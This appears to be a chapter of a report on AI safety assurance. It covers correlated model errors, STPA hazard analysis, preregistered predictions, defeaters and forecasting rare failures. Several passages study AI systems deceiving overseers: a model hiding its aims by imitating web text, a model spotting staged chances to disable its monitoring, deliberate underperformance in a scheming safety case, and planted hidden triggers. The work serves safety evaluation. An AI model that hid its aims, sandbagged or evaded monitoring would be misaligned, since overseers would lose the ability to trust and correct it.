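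Measurements on pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics questions and found 17 that every model got wrong. That is more than twice the number predicted from the correlations between pairs, though 17 questions allow only a rough estimate. Voting cannot help on such questions because no model has the right answer. It can also fail when at least one of the models is right. On Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

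Choosing models from different families may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly. Because these models made many errors, each one's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation.

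Correlation matters far more when errors are rare. If two models each err once in 1,000 cases and the correlation between their errors is 0.26, they err together about once in 3,800 cases, compared with once in a million if their errors were independent. A correlation measured on frequent errors may not hold for rare ones, but the results of Nogueira and colleagues on edge cases give little reason to expect it to be lower.

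Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about one of them. The hospital could do this with "this dose is above the limit" and "this dose is within the limit". But if both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, this method can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

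A person may be a more independent check than another model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study of 568 forecasting questions from 2026, the errors of three leading models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This is a reason to keep the pharmacist, but only if the pharmacist has information of their own. A pharmacist who sees the same wrong weight on the screen will tend to make the same mistake as the software.

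### The Composable Assurance Framework

A developer who cannot multiply failure rates still needs some rule for combining test results. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026) proposes software that would combine them automatically whenever a developer changes a part. This Composable Assurance Framework stores each test result as a record with six fields: the property's name, a plain-language description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field identifies the exact version of the part tested, so nobody can mistake a result for last month's model for a result for today's. The context field lists the conditions under which the result holds.

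Three operations work on these records. Propagation updates a result when a part changes. Aggregation combines results from parts that work side by side. Dependency makes one claim conditional on others, for example by accepting a retriever's test score only if its training finished properly. The software also blocks any release that does not meet a policy the developer sets.

The records would make it easier to keep a safety case up to date, but the rules for combining them can give false reassurance. Zhao's example of propagation adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate to 8,000 that are 95% accurate, and calculates an average of 92%. That average is correct for the collection, but if half of the users' questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy across their questions is only 87.5%.

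The example of aggregation is more serious, because the suggested rule can overstate how robust a system is. Two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and Zhao suggests that a "conservative" rule might give the combination the lower score, 0.6. Suppose the scores are the shares of cases each model gets right, and the system needs both to be right. In 100 cases, the first model fails on 20 and the second on 40. If they fail on different cases, the system gets only 40 right.

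| How the failures fall | Share of cases in which both parts are right |
|---|---|
| The second part fails in every case where the first does | 0.60 |
| Failures are independent | 0.48 |
| The parts never fail on the same case | 0.40 |

The supposedly conservative rule gives the best possible result, but the guaranteed result is only 0.8 + 0.6 − 1, or 0.4. Failing together is an advantage here because overlapping failures spoil fewer cases, although it is very harmful when one part is supposed to catch the other's errors.

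A majority vote can also do worse than its weakest member. Suppose three models are each right on 60 of 100 questions. They might all be right on the same 40, with only one of them right on each of the other 60. The majority is then right on only 40. Zhao presents the minimum as one possible rule and allows developers to choose others, so the framework does not depend on it. But a developer who used it would approve systems based on a score they might not reach.

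Dependency can also hide gaps. In one example policy, a chatbot counts as truthful if its documents are accurate and its retriever finds the right ones. The only test of the language model is whether it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, so a model that misreads accurate documents would pass.

A safer rule is to add failure rates. If the system works whenever every part works, its failure rate is at most the sum of the parts' failure rates, whether or not the failures are independent. A system of ten parts that each fail once in 1,000 cases fails at most once in 100. The guarantee is weak for a long chain of parts, and it applies only to accidents in which at least one part fails.

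### Accidents in which nothing fails

In many accidents, every part does what its specification requires. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this point famous in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. If the system is also tightly coupled, trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow thought accidents were inevitable in systems with both features, and that society should give up some of these systems, including nuclear power. Backups do not necessarily help, because they also add complexity.

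Leveson, who had worked on the 27 programs, developed the point into an engineering method. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," she told Control, a magazine for engineers. She treats safety as a control problem, in which the whole system has to keep its parts within safe limits. She is also less pessimistic than Perrow. Engineers cannot foresee every accident, but they can rule out classes of them, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or using plugs that fit only the right socket.

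The idea that somebody must be responsible for the safety of the whole is older than either of them. According to NASA's *introduction to system safety* (2013), each American engineer developing the Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s was responsible for the reliability of one component, and nobody was specifically responsible for the safety of the system. System safety grew out of such projects, whose designs were too new for engineers to rely on long experience.

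NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, is a standard example. The most likely course of events was this:

1. High above the surface, the lander unfolded its three legs for landing.
2. The jolt made a sensor in at least one leg briefly signal that it had touched the ground. Earlier tests of the legs had produced such signals.
3. The software was already reading the sensors, although it was too early to act on them. It recorded a touchdown and kept the record.
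4. About 40 metres up, the software began to use the record to decide when to stop the engines. The record showed a touchdown, so it stopped them at once.
5. The lander fell the rest of the way and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody can be certain what caused the failure. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists an early engine shutdown first among several causes the review board considered plausible.

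The legs unfolded as intended, and brief false signals are normal for sensors of this kind. The software's specification did not mention the false signals or require the software to discard them. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) attributes the loss partly to the missing code and inadequate testing. Both descriptions are fair, but testing the software against its specification would not have found the missing line. In assume-guarantee terms, the software's assumption was that a touchdown signal meant a touchdown, and nobody checked it against the behaviour of the legs.

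A test of the legs and software together could have found the problem. Engineers ran one, but they had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the false signal never reached the software. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) trace all accidents of modern aircraft to problems with the safety requirements or the analysis behind them, and none to a failure to check that a system met its requirements. Their most extreme example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. One faulty sensor could make an automatic system push the aircraft's nose down, and the developers had not dealt with that hazard properly.

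This record also supports testing parts. The industry spends so much time and money finding implementation errors that they do not cause these accidents. AI has not reached that stage. In their longer report on dependability, Bloomfield and Rushby judge current AI components so unreliable that component failures remain a significant danger in any system that uses them. A hospital therefore has to worry about a model that gets doses wrong as well as unexpected interactions between parts that work.

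### Looking for unsafe interactions

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson wanted explanations of accidents to go beyond blame and include social and organisational causes. Her model, STAMP, starts from constraints that the whole system must never violate. *System safety engineering* (2014) gives the example of the chemical plant at Bhopal, where the constraint was that a toxic chemical must never touch water. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to look for possible violations before they happen.

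Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the constraints that would prevent them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, showing the commands sent to the process and the feedback that comes back. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these things, such as a false belief about the process.

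| Step | Mars Polar Lander | Dosing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | The lander must not hit the surface too fast | Nobody may approve a dose that is unsafe for the patient |
| Command | Software stops the engines | Pharmacist approves the dose |
| How it becomes dangerous | It comes too early, above the surface | The dose suits a patient of another weight |
| Why it might happen | A false signal has left a record of a touchdown | The screen shows the wrong weight that the model and checker used |
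| Possible remedy | Discard signals from before the final descent | A nurse confirms the weight at the bedside |

Nothing in the table requires a pharmacist, sensor or program to fail. The analysis starts with the dangerous command and works back to the information behind it, so the hospital could find the shared weight even if every component had passed its tests.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a machine-learned system for monitoring prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many hazards the analysts missed or whether accidents became rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis harder than writing good safety requirements, and it depends on human skill and experience. A spacecraft's engines have a short list of possible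 commands, but no analyst could list every command available to a general assistant that can write and run its own programs.

Some dangerous combinations of models have no designer who could analyse them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can get harmful results by dividing a task between two models that are each safe by the usual tests. One model is capable but refuses harmful requests, while the other does not refuse but is too weak to do much harm alone. Each developer's test results may be accurate, but neither developer controls the other model or can prevent the combination. A developer who claims that a model adds little to the danger of misuse therefore has to consider which other models people can already use.

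AI agents can also cause trouble when they interact, even without a human attacker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Hammond and colleagues, groups these problems into conflict, collusion and failure to coordinate. For example, two purchasing agents that each follow sensible rules might keep outbidding each other for the same scarce drug. The survey mainly describes what could go wrong, so a hospital can draw questions from it for its own analysis but won't find a failure rate to put into a safety case.

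### What to add to the component results

Component results can support a claim about the whole system if the developer also has evidence about how the parts interact. Some of that evidence should come from analysis during design. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers look for causes that could make backups fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the backups fail differently. In the dosing assistant, the checker could take the patient's weight from the bedside scales instead of the retriever. If the retriever then fetched the wrong record, the model would still propose the wrong dose, but the checker would compare it with the right limit. Using separate data sources is a better reason to expect the two programs to fail differently than having different companies write them.

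The hospital also needs integration tests, which run the parts together. Like black-box tests, these cannot establish a rate of one in a million, but they can check particular assumptions with far fewer cases. The assumption that a pharmacist catches nine in ten wrong doses might come from a study in which pharmacists knew they were looking for errors. The hospital could instead plant 50 wrong doses, each based on another patient's weight, among a month's ordinary requests, with someone ready to stop any that the pharmacist approves. If the pharmacist catches only 15, the hospital should not use the figure of nine in ten for this kind of error. Engineers must also repeat the relevant tests after they correct a fault in the test itself, as the lander's wiring shows.

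Once the system is in use, operating data can reveal interactions that nobody thought to test. In an example from Zhao's framework, a chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5% after release, and the software alerts the engineers and restores an earlier version. For rare harms, a hospital should also record near misses, in which one safeguard failed and another caught the error. Near misses are much more common than accidents and provide evidence about whether the safeguards fail together.

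At 500 requests a day, an overdose would get past the checker about once in 200 days if the model and the checker failed independently. If the checker instead misses half of the model's overdoses, one will reach the pharmacist about every four days. The chance of two in the first month would be only about one in 100 if the failures were independent, so the hospital could discover within weeks that its calculation was wrong. But to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000, the hospital would need about 600 days without an overdose reaching the pharmacist, and it would have to leave the model, the checker and the records system unchanged during that time.

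## Turning a rule of thumb into a prediction that can fail

The hospital can learn from its 50 planted wrong doses because it has already committed to a figure, nine in ten caught, that the result could contradict. Many beliefs about AI safety involve no such commitment. A developer who believes that safety training makes models honest can blame one lie on a gap in the training data and the next on a badly worded question, without ever having to give up the belief. Such a belief is a rule of thumb, a general view about what makes AI safer with no stated result that would count against it. An advance prediction is a claim, fixed before a test, about what the result will be and what result would refute the claim.

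### Why the order matters

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he distrusted Marx's theory of history and Freudian psychoanalysis because their supporters could adjust them to explain any event. Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, implied that starlight passing the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers watching the eclipse of 1919 could have measured a different value.

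In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) argues that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. This standard is more useful to a hospital, which needs positive grounds for using a system, than Popper's view that surviving a test doesn't make a theory probable. Suppose the hospital claims that its assistant gets fewer than one dose in 1,000 wrong. An assistant that errs once in 1,000 doses would still get through 100 tests without an error nine times in ten, so passing them is weak evidence for the claim. It would get through 3,000 without an error only one time in 20, so a run of 3,000 is a severe test.

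In engineering, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, similarly require evidence e to distinguish a claim c from its opposite. One measure they recommend is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

The score is near 1 for evidence that strongly favours the claim and 0 for evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Suppose the assistant's error rate is one in 10,000 if the hospital is right and one in 1,000 if it is wrong. A run of 100 correct doses then scores 0.04, and a run of 3,000 scores 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating actual numbers, but think that even a rough comparison guards against confirmation bias.

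A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher suggests why a claim should come before the results. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts heads for the next flip. Another predicts all 100 flips in advance, in writing, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person's prediction for the last flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is one in 2^99, so the second person probably has some method that works.

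John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought the timing of a hypothesis added no support in itself. Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis early usually have other reasons for it, and these reasons provide the extra support. Mayo also gives an example of a claim that is built from the data but still well tested. When a teacher calculates a class's average from the students' scores, the average fits the scores because it was calculated from them, but it could hardly fit them if it were wrong.

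The timing of a claim therefore matters mainly as a sign of how much freedom someone had to choose one that fitted the results. Suppose a developer measures 20 aspects of a model's behaviour after a useless change to its training, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to improve. The chance that at least one seems to improve is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If the developer reports only that one, readers cannot tell that there were 19 other results.

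Preregistration deals with this by recording the claim and the planned analysis before the results exist. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. In the 25 later trials, researchers had to declare their outcomes in advance, and only two trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Twelve of the 25 found a benefit on some other measure of heart health, which the researchers might once have presented as the main result.

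All the later trials were preregistered and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of preregistration from that of other changes, such as a shortage of effective new drugs. The effect is also not universal. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) argues that registering a plan doesn't help readers judge a test's severity if researchers may deviate from the plan. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistics do not require preregistration. These are good reasons not to treat preregistration as a guarantee, but it is still useful for safety cases, because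 a developer has more to gain from a favourable result than most scientists do, and readers rarely see the analyses that the developer dropped.

### What a prediction has to specify

A usable prediction includes a property, the inputs it covers, a numerical bound, a test, the result that would refute it, and the decision that follows. For the dose-limit checker, the property is that it blocks overdoses. The inputs are every drug in its table at every weight it accepts, and the bound is zero misses. The test is to enter the first dose above each limit, and a single overdose that passes refutes the prediction. The hospital then keeps the checker out of use until someone has corrected it and rerun all the tests. Without stated inputs, the supplier could dismiss any failure as outside the claim. The hospital also states the decision in advance because it might otherwise use the checker despite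 a failure.

Some of this is already in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Developers would state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they had preregistered these conditions. They would also predict how models will perform in the near future. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it completely and still describe a weak test.

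Commitments must be especially strict for language models, because researchers usually write the criteria in ordinary words, which are easy to reinterpret. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers locked their predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts in one file before collecting any data. If they find a mistake in a criterion afterwards, the old file remains the record for the experiments already run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes registering a protocol in March 2026 and then running it on models released later, so the researchers could not have tried it on those models first and hidden a bad result.

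### Does safety training carry over to new languages?

The belief that safety training carries over to new languages can become a prediction in six steps. The numbers are invented.

1. **Property:** The model refuses requests for help with poisoning someone. In English it complies with about 1% of them.
2. **Inputs:** A "new" language is one that does not appear in the safety training data, but in which the model answers ordinary questions well. Once the developer has frozen the model, an outsider picks ten such languages at random.
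3. **Bound:** The model complies with fewer than 3% of the requests in each language.
4. **Test:** Native speakers translate 1,000 requests into each language and judge the replies.
5. **Refuting result:** The model complies with more than 20 requests in any one language.
6. **Decision:** The developer blocks all languages outside the safety training data until a retrained model passes a new test.

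The limit is 20 rather than 30 so that a language with a true rate of 3% would pass only about one time in 30. If the training carries over perfectly and the true rate is 1% everywhere, all ten languages will pass nearly 99% of the time. The model must also answer ordinary questions well, because otherwise a model that understood nothing would pass by giving a poisoner no useful help.

Suppose nine languages pass, but the model complies with 64 requests in Yoruba. The developer might claim that safety training carries over only to languages with a large written literature. Popper objected to revising a theory to save it from a failed test if nobody could test the revision independently. In a classic example, defenders of the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston proposed that it had negative weight after chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn.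 The developer's narrower claim is acceptable if it leads to a prediction about untested languages, but the Yoruba result cannot count as evidence for it.

### Does a second model make the system safer?

Testing the belief that a second model makes a system safer by reviewing the first requires comparing the system with and without the reviewer. In the hospital, the test should count the wrong doses that pharmacists approve, so pharmacists have to take part. The wrong doses should be ones that the first model actually proposed, because two models often make the same mistakes.

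The hospital collects 2,000 such doses by running the model on old prescriptions, and mixes them with correct ones. Half go to pharmacists who work as usual and half to pharmacists who also see the reviewer's verdict. The hospital predicts that the reviewer will at least halve the number of wrong doses approved. It will count the prediction as wrong if the group with the reviewer approves more than three-quarters as many wrong doses as the other group. A useless reviewer would pass this test by luck about one time in 60, while one that truly halves the number would fail less than one time in 100. The reviewer must also block no more than one correct dose in 100, because it could otherwise pass by blocking everything.

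| | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer, as hoped | With the reviewer, prediction refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the reviewer | – | 600 | 600 |
| Caught by the pharmacists | 900 | 360 | 280 |
| Approved | 100 | 40 | 120 |

The reviewer performs equally well in the last two columns, but in the final one pharmacists trust it and check less carefully, catching only seven in ten of the wrong doses that remain. The hospital can reject the claim that the reviewer halves the errors, but it cannot conclude that the reviewer does harm, because the difference between 120 and 100 could be chance. It could leave the reviewer out, or hide its verdict until the pharmacist has decided and test that arrangement with new cases. Even a good result might be too favourable, because pharmacists who see many wrong doses in a test may stay more alert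 than they would on an ordinary day.

### Testing the developers and their methods

A developer who passes one such test may have understood the model or may have been lucky. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a proposal from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Chan suggests a more direct way to measure that understanding. A regulator could take the tests a developer has already run and build a new set with more varied inputs. The developer would read a detailed description of the new tests and predict, without running them, whether the model would succeed at each. If the predictions were little better than chance, the regulator could require more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

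Chan treats 50% accuracy as chance for yes-or-no questions, but this is too easy to beat if most of the answers are the same. If a model succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks, a developer who always predicts success scores 90%. Chan also suggests a better standard, which is to compare the developer with outsiders who know only basic facts, such as the model's size. Chan warns that penalising developers more for underestimating a model's abilities would encourage them to overestimate, so regulators might need to judge developers' reasoning too.

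It is also unclear whether making these predictions is worth the effort. Chan acknowledges that a developer could run the wider set of tests instead, and if the model does well on all of them, it may not matter that nobody predicted the details. That is a fair point about situations the tests cover, but predictions add something when the developer also has to make claims about situations that no test covers. Barrett and colleagues would extend the idea to the people who decide on a release. They would have to show that they can predict how the system behaves and can explain and challenge the case for it, and they would record what they do not understand. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

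In 2023 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a much stricter test. A language model produces text by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. Under Turner's proposal, a government would supply a varied set of prompts, and developers would have to predict these probabilities within a set margin, without running the model. They could get help from other AI systems only if they could predict those systems equally well. Turner expected this to reward companies for building models they understood, but thought that predicting even a tiny two-layer model would probably require a serious research effort.

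Turner first presented the test as a sufficient condition for releasing a powerful model. He withdrew that claim in June 2023 after a critic gave a counterexample, but still thought the test useful alongside others. In the counterexample, a very capable model hides its aims by imitating ordinary web text almost perfectly. Anyone good at predicting web text could predict the model and pass the test, until the model saw an opportunity and did something else. Whether or not such models are likely, the counterexample shows that a developer can predict a model's words without understanding its aims. In March 2024 Turner stopped endorsing the proposal altogether, for the separate reason that he no longer believed in this kind of deception.

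Testbed evaluations measure how well safety methods work on problems where somebody knows the answer, much as engineers test rocket parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers before launch. For example, one team can train hidden faults into some models and ask another team to find them. Researchers can also train a model to be honest on questions a ten-year-old could check, then test whether it stays honest on questions only experts can check. This test stands in for the case people worry about, in which no human can check the answers.

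Such tests suit advance predictions. An auditing team might predict that it will find the hidden fault in at least 18 of 20 models and wrongly flag at most one of 20 sound ones. A method that finds only 70% of faults would find 18 or more about one time in 28. However, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. On one benchmark of hidden triggers, methods that searched for short, simple patterns did well because most of the planted triggers were simple. Testbeds therefore need many kinds of fault, preferably planted by people who want the auditors to fail.

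### Defeaters

Safety cases also contain claims that no single test can settle, such as the claim that a list of hazards is complete. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, deals with these by recording specific doubts, called defeaters. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For instance, testers wrote the overdoses used to test the checker, so the results may not hold for overdoses that the model produces. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of an overdose that the checker let through.

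Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, compare the role of defeaters, which are doubts about steps in a safety case, to that of falsification in science. Somebody investigates each doubt and writes a short argument for or against it. Until the doubt is resolved, the step it challenges and every claim that depends on that step count as unsupported. If the doubt is justified, the developer has to change the system or the safety case, or accept the flaw as a remaining risk if it is small enough. If the doubt is mistaken, the record stays in the file for later reviewers who may have the same worry. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows unrefuted defeaters in a finished case only if they have been accepted as remaining risks.

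An advance prediction is often the best way to resolve a defeater. The hospital could answer the doubt about the testers' overdoses by predicting that the checker will block 300 overdoses in a row from the model itself. The main danger is that developers will raise only doubts they can easily answer. Outsiders can help by writing counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case is wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes three. In one, the reviewers pointed out that Google DeepMind had not proved that its model wasn't deliberately underperforming, and that its stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested.

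Answering each doubt separately can still leave too much risk overall. If a safety case depends on ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. Critics have made a similar objection to Mayo's hope that severe tests of narrow claims can build support for a broad theory.

### Objections to advance predictions

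Once developers know how a regulator will measure a property, they can aim for the measurement instead of the property. Volkswagen did this when it manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. One reader of Turner's proposal noted that a developer could pass by training a model to be very simple unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. The usual remedy is to draw the test inputs at random, from a source close to real use, after the developer has frozen the model. This works well against ordinary over-tuning. If a developer prepares for the language test by improving refusals in every language, that is the result the test was meant to produce. Random inputs work less well against deliberate cheating, and detecting it may require an outsider to inspect the model or its training.

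Predictions also miss hazards that nobody has listed. Developers can partly address this by predicting how often new kinds of incident will occur. Suppose the hospital has logged 200 incidents, and six kinds of incident have each occurred only once. A standard statistical estimate puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at 6/200, or 3%. If 30 of the next 200 are of new kinds, the hospital has good evidence that its list is far from complete. But the estimate applies only while conditions stay the same, and it doesn't show how serious the next new kind of incident will be. Developers still need open-ended testing by people trying to find problems, and a failure counts against a system whether or not anyone predicted it.

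A correct prediction can also come from a wrong theory. In the language test, perhaps the translators kept the English names of poisons, and the model refused because it recognised those words. The developer could check by translating the names too, since the model would still refuse if it understood the requests but would comply if it relied on the English words. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) takes the same approach, using tests that would probably expose an algorithm that predicts something other than what its makers intended. The approach works only for rival explanations that somebody has thought of. A wrong theory matters less if the system will stay within the tested conditions. For example, a checker that has blocked every possible overdose is safe even if its engineers misunderstand why.

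The hardest objection is that nobody can safely test for the failure that matters most in a very capable system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". To find out directly whether an AI would seize control if it could, developers would have to give it a real opportunity, and if it did seize control, they might not get a second attempt. They can run tests only where failure is survivable, and then have to predict how the AI will behave where failure isn't survivable. As systems become more capable, fewer situations are safe to test in.

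Carlsmith replies that people sometimes make such predictions successfully. For example, you can be confident that a close friend who has never had the chance to kill you wouldn't do it, and the first moon landing succeeded. Developers can also run far more experiments on an AI than psychologists can on a person. They could study how its behaviour changes between one safe situation and another, predict the next change, and test the prediction. The AI needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, and tools that reveal its reasoning could help.

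These replies show that a justified prediction is possible, but the analogies are weaker than they look. The engineers who planned the moon landing knew the relevant physics and had flown most of the equipment before, and they were not dealing with a system that might try to mislead them, as an AI might. Carlsmith recognises this difficulty and considers stopping an AI from faking good behaviour in safe tests one of the main unsolved parts of the problem. Suppose a developer predicts that a model will turn down 3,000 staged chances to disable its own monitoring, and it does. If a dangerous model would have recognised the staging and turned them down too, the result is equally likely whether the model is safe or dangerous, and it scores close to zero on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure. But if the model takes even one of those chances, the prediction has failed, and the developer has found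 out while it is still safe to stop.

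## How well the behaviour of AI models has been predicted

Since 2023, developers and researchers have tried to forecast many aspects of how AI models behave. They made some forecasts before the results existed, tested others on held-back results, and worked out the rest after the results were known. The most accurate forecasts mostly concern quantities that matter little in a safety case.

### Forecasts of ability

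In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described two forecasts. One was for the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, on some of the company's own code that the model had not seen in training. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models in the same way and fitted their losses with the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the amount of computing used in training, b is negative, and c is a floor that no amount of computing would get below. None of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to it.

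The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI assumed that the logarithm of the pass rate moves towards zero as a power of C. For example, if a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and each tenfold increase in computing cuts the size of that logarithm by a little over half, the pass rate rises to 34%, then 61%, then 79%. OpenAI recorded this forecast before the training finished. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because smaller models' results on them gave too little to extrapolate from, and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

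Other trends did not continue. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise, for instance when someone took a bad bet and happened to win. Models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply.

Some of these jumps come from the scoring, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 59%. Someone tracking its accuracy on single digits would have expected the increase. Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast because they depend on the probability the model assigns to each wrong option as well as to the right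 one. Researchers can generally forecast an ability fairly well if smaller models already show measurable partial success, and poorly if they show none.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to make rewarded replies more likely, may have its own regularities. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one dominant direction of change in a model's weights accounted for over 99% of the gains in reasoning. In tests on eight models, this change grew linearly during training. The researchers extended the line from an early part of training, which sped training up by as much as 2.5 times and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The forecast requires data from the early part of the same run.

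A forecast of a model's loss adds little to a safety case, because there is no known formula for predicting from loss how well the model could help a poisoner. A forecast of a specific dangerous ability would be more useful, but once the model exists, the developer can test for that ability directly. Such forecasts therefore mainly help developers plan, for instance when deciding which safeguards must be ready before training ends.

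### Rare behaviour extrapolated from samples

Failure rates matter more to a safety case, and the rare ones are hard to measure. By the zero-failure formula, 1,000 harmless replies to 1,000 prompts support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 330. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of the same prompts by measuring how close each one came to producing a failure. The method has five steps:

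1. Draw the test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in use.
2. For each prompt, find the elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, testers can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Otherwise they have to ask the same question hundreds of times.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
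4. Take the ten highest scores. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
5. Extend the line. The worst of n prompts should have a score of about −(ln n + b)/a, which testers convert back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. It means that when the probability is written as odds, such as one in 1,000,000, the number of zeros shrinks by a constant proportion for each tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces instructions for a poison once in 1,000,000 replies, and the worst of 1,000 prompts does so once in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four, and the forecast is that it will fall by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

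| Prompts | Exponent | Chance that the worst prompt works | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to elicit instructions for making a dangerous substance. They tested several of Anthropic's Claude models on ten chemicals and nine biological substances. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The remaining 28% must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even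 these misses were small in absolute terms, but they would matter in a safety case with a target of one in a million.

The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. It also did fairly well on a more realistic measure, whether any of many sampled replies contained useful instructions. On that measure, it correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

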